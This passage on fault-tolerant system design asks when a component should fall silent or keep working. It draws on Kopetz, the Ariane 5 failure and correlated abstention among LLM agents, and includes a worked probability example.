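Falling silent helps only if something else can do the work or the system can safely stop, as a train can at a red signal. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and electronic steering without a mechanical backup also has to keep working. If the steering's only remaining sensor gives rough but usable readings, H is negative and the sensor should stay on.

Kopetz calls for a separate "never-give-up" strategy for faults that a design can't fully tolerate. His example is a disturbance that briefly stops all communication and more than one node. If every suspect node then had to disconnect, nothing might be left running, so the system needs a plan for restoring essential functions with whatever still works.

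A component may also need to keep working while it withdraws. O'Keeffe's worn robots usually did better driving back to base than shutting down in place. A server can finish transferring its data before it stops, as long as the data is still correct.

Silence is most dangerous when one cause can silence every copy of a component, as happened to the two guidance units on Ariane 5. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar risk among LLM agents, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models can share a weakness and fail on the same input. If they all follow the same rule for abstaining, one unusual request could make them all abstain.

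Suppose each of three agents falls silent on 1% of requests. If they do so independently, all three are silent on one request in a million. If a tenth of each agent's silences have a cause that affects all three, they are all silent on about one request in 1,000. Adding more agents of the same kind would barely lower this rate.

Using different models or software can reduce shared causes of failure, although measured correlations between models suggest it won't remove them. Designers can also let the last working copy keep running after a fault that would normally silence it. This might have saved Ariane 5, but it would also keep a bad sensor in control if the shared fault corrupted its data. Designers therefore have to decide for each function whether wrong output or no output is worse.
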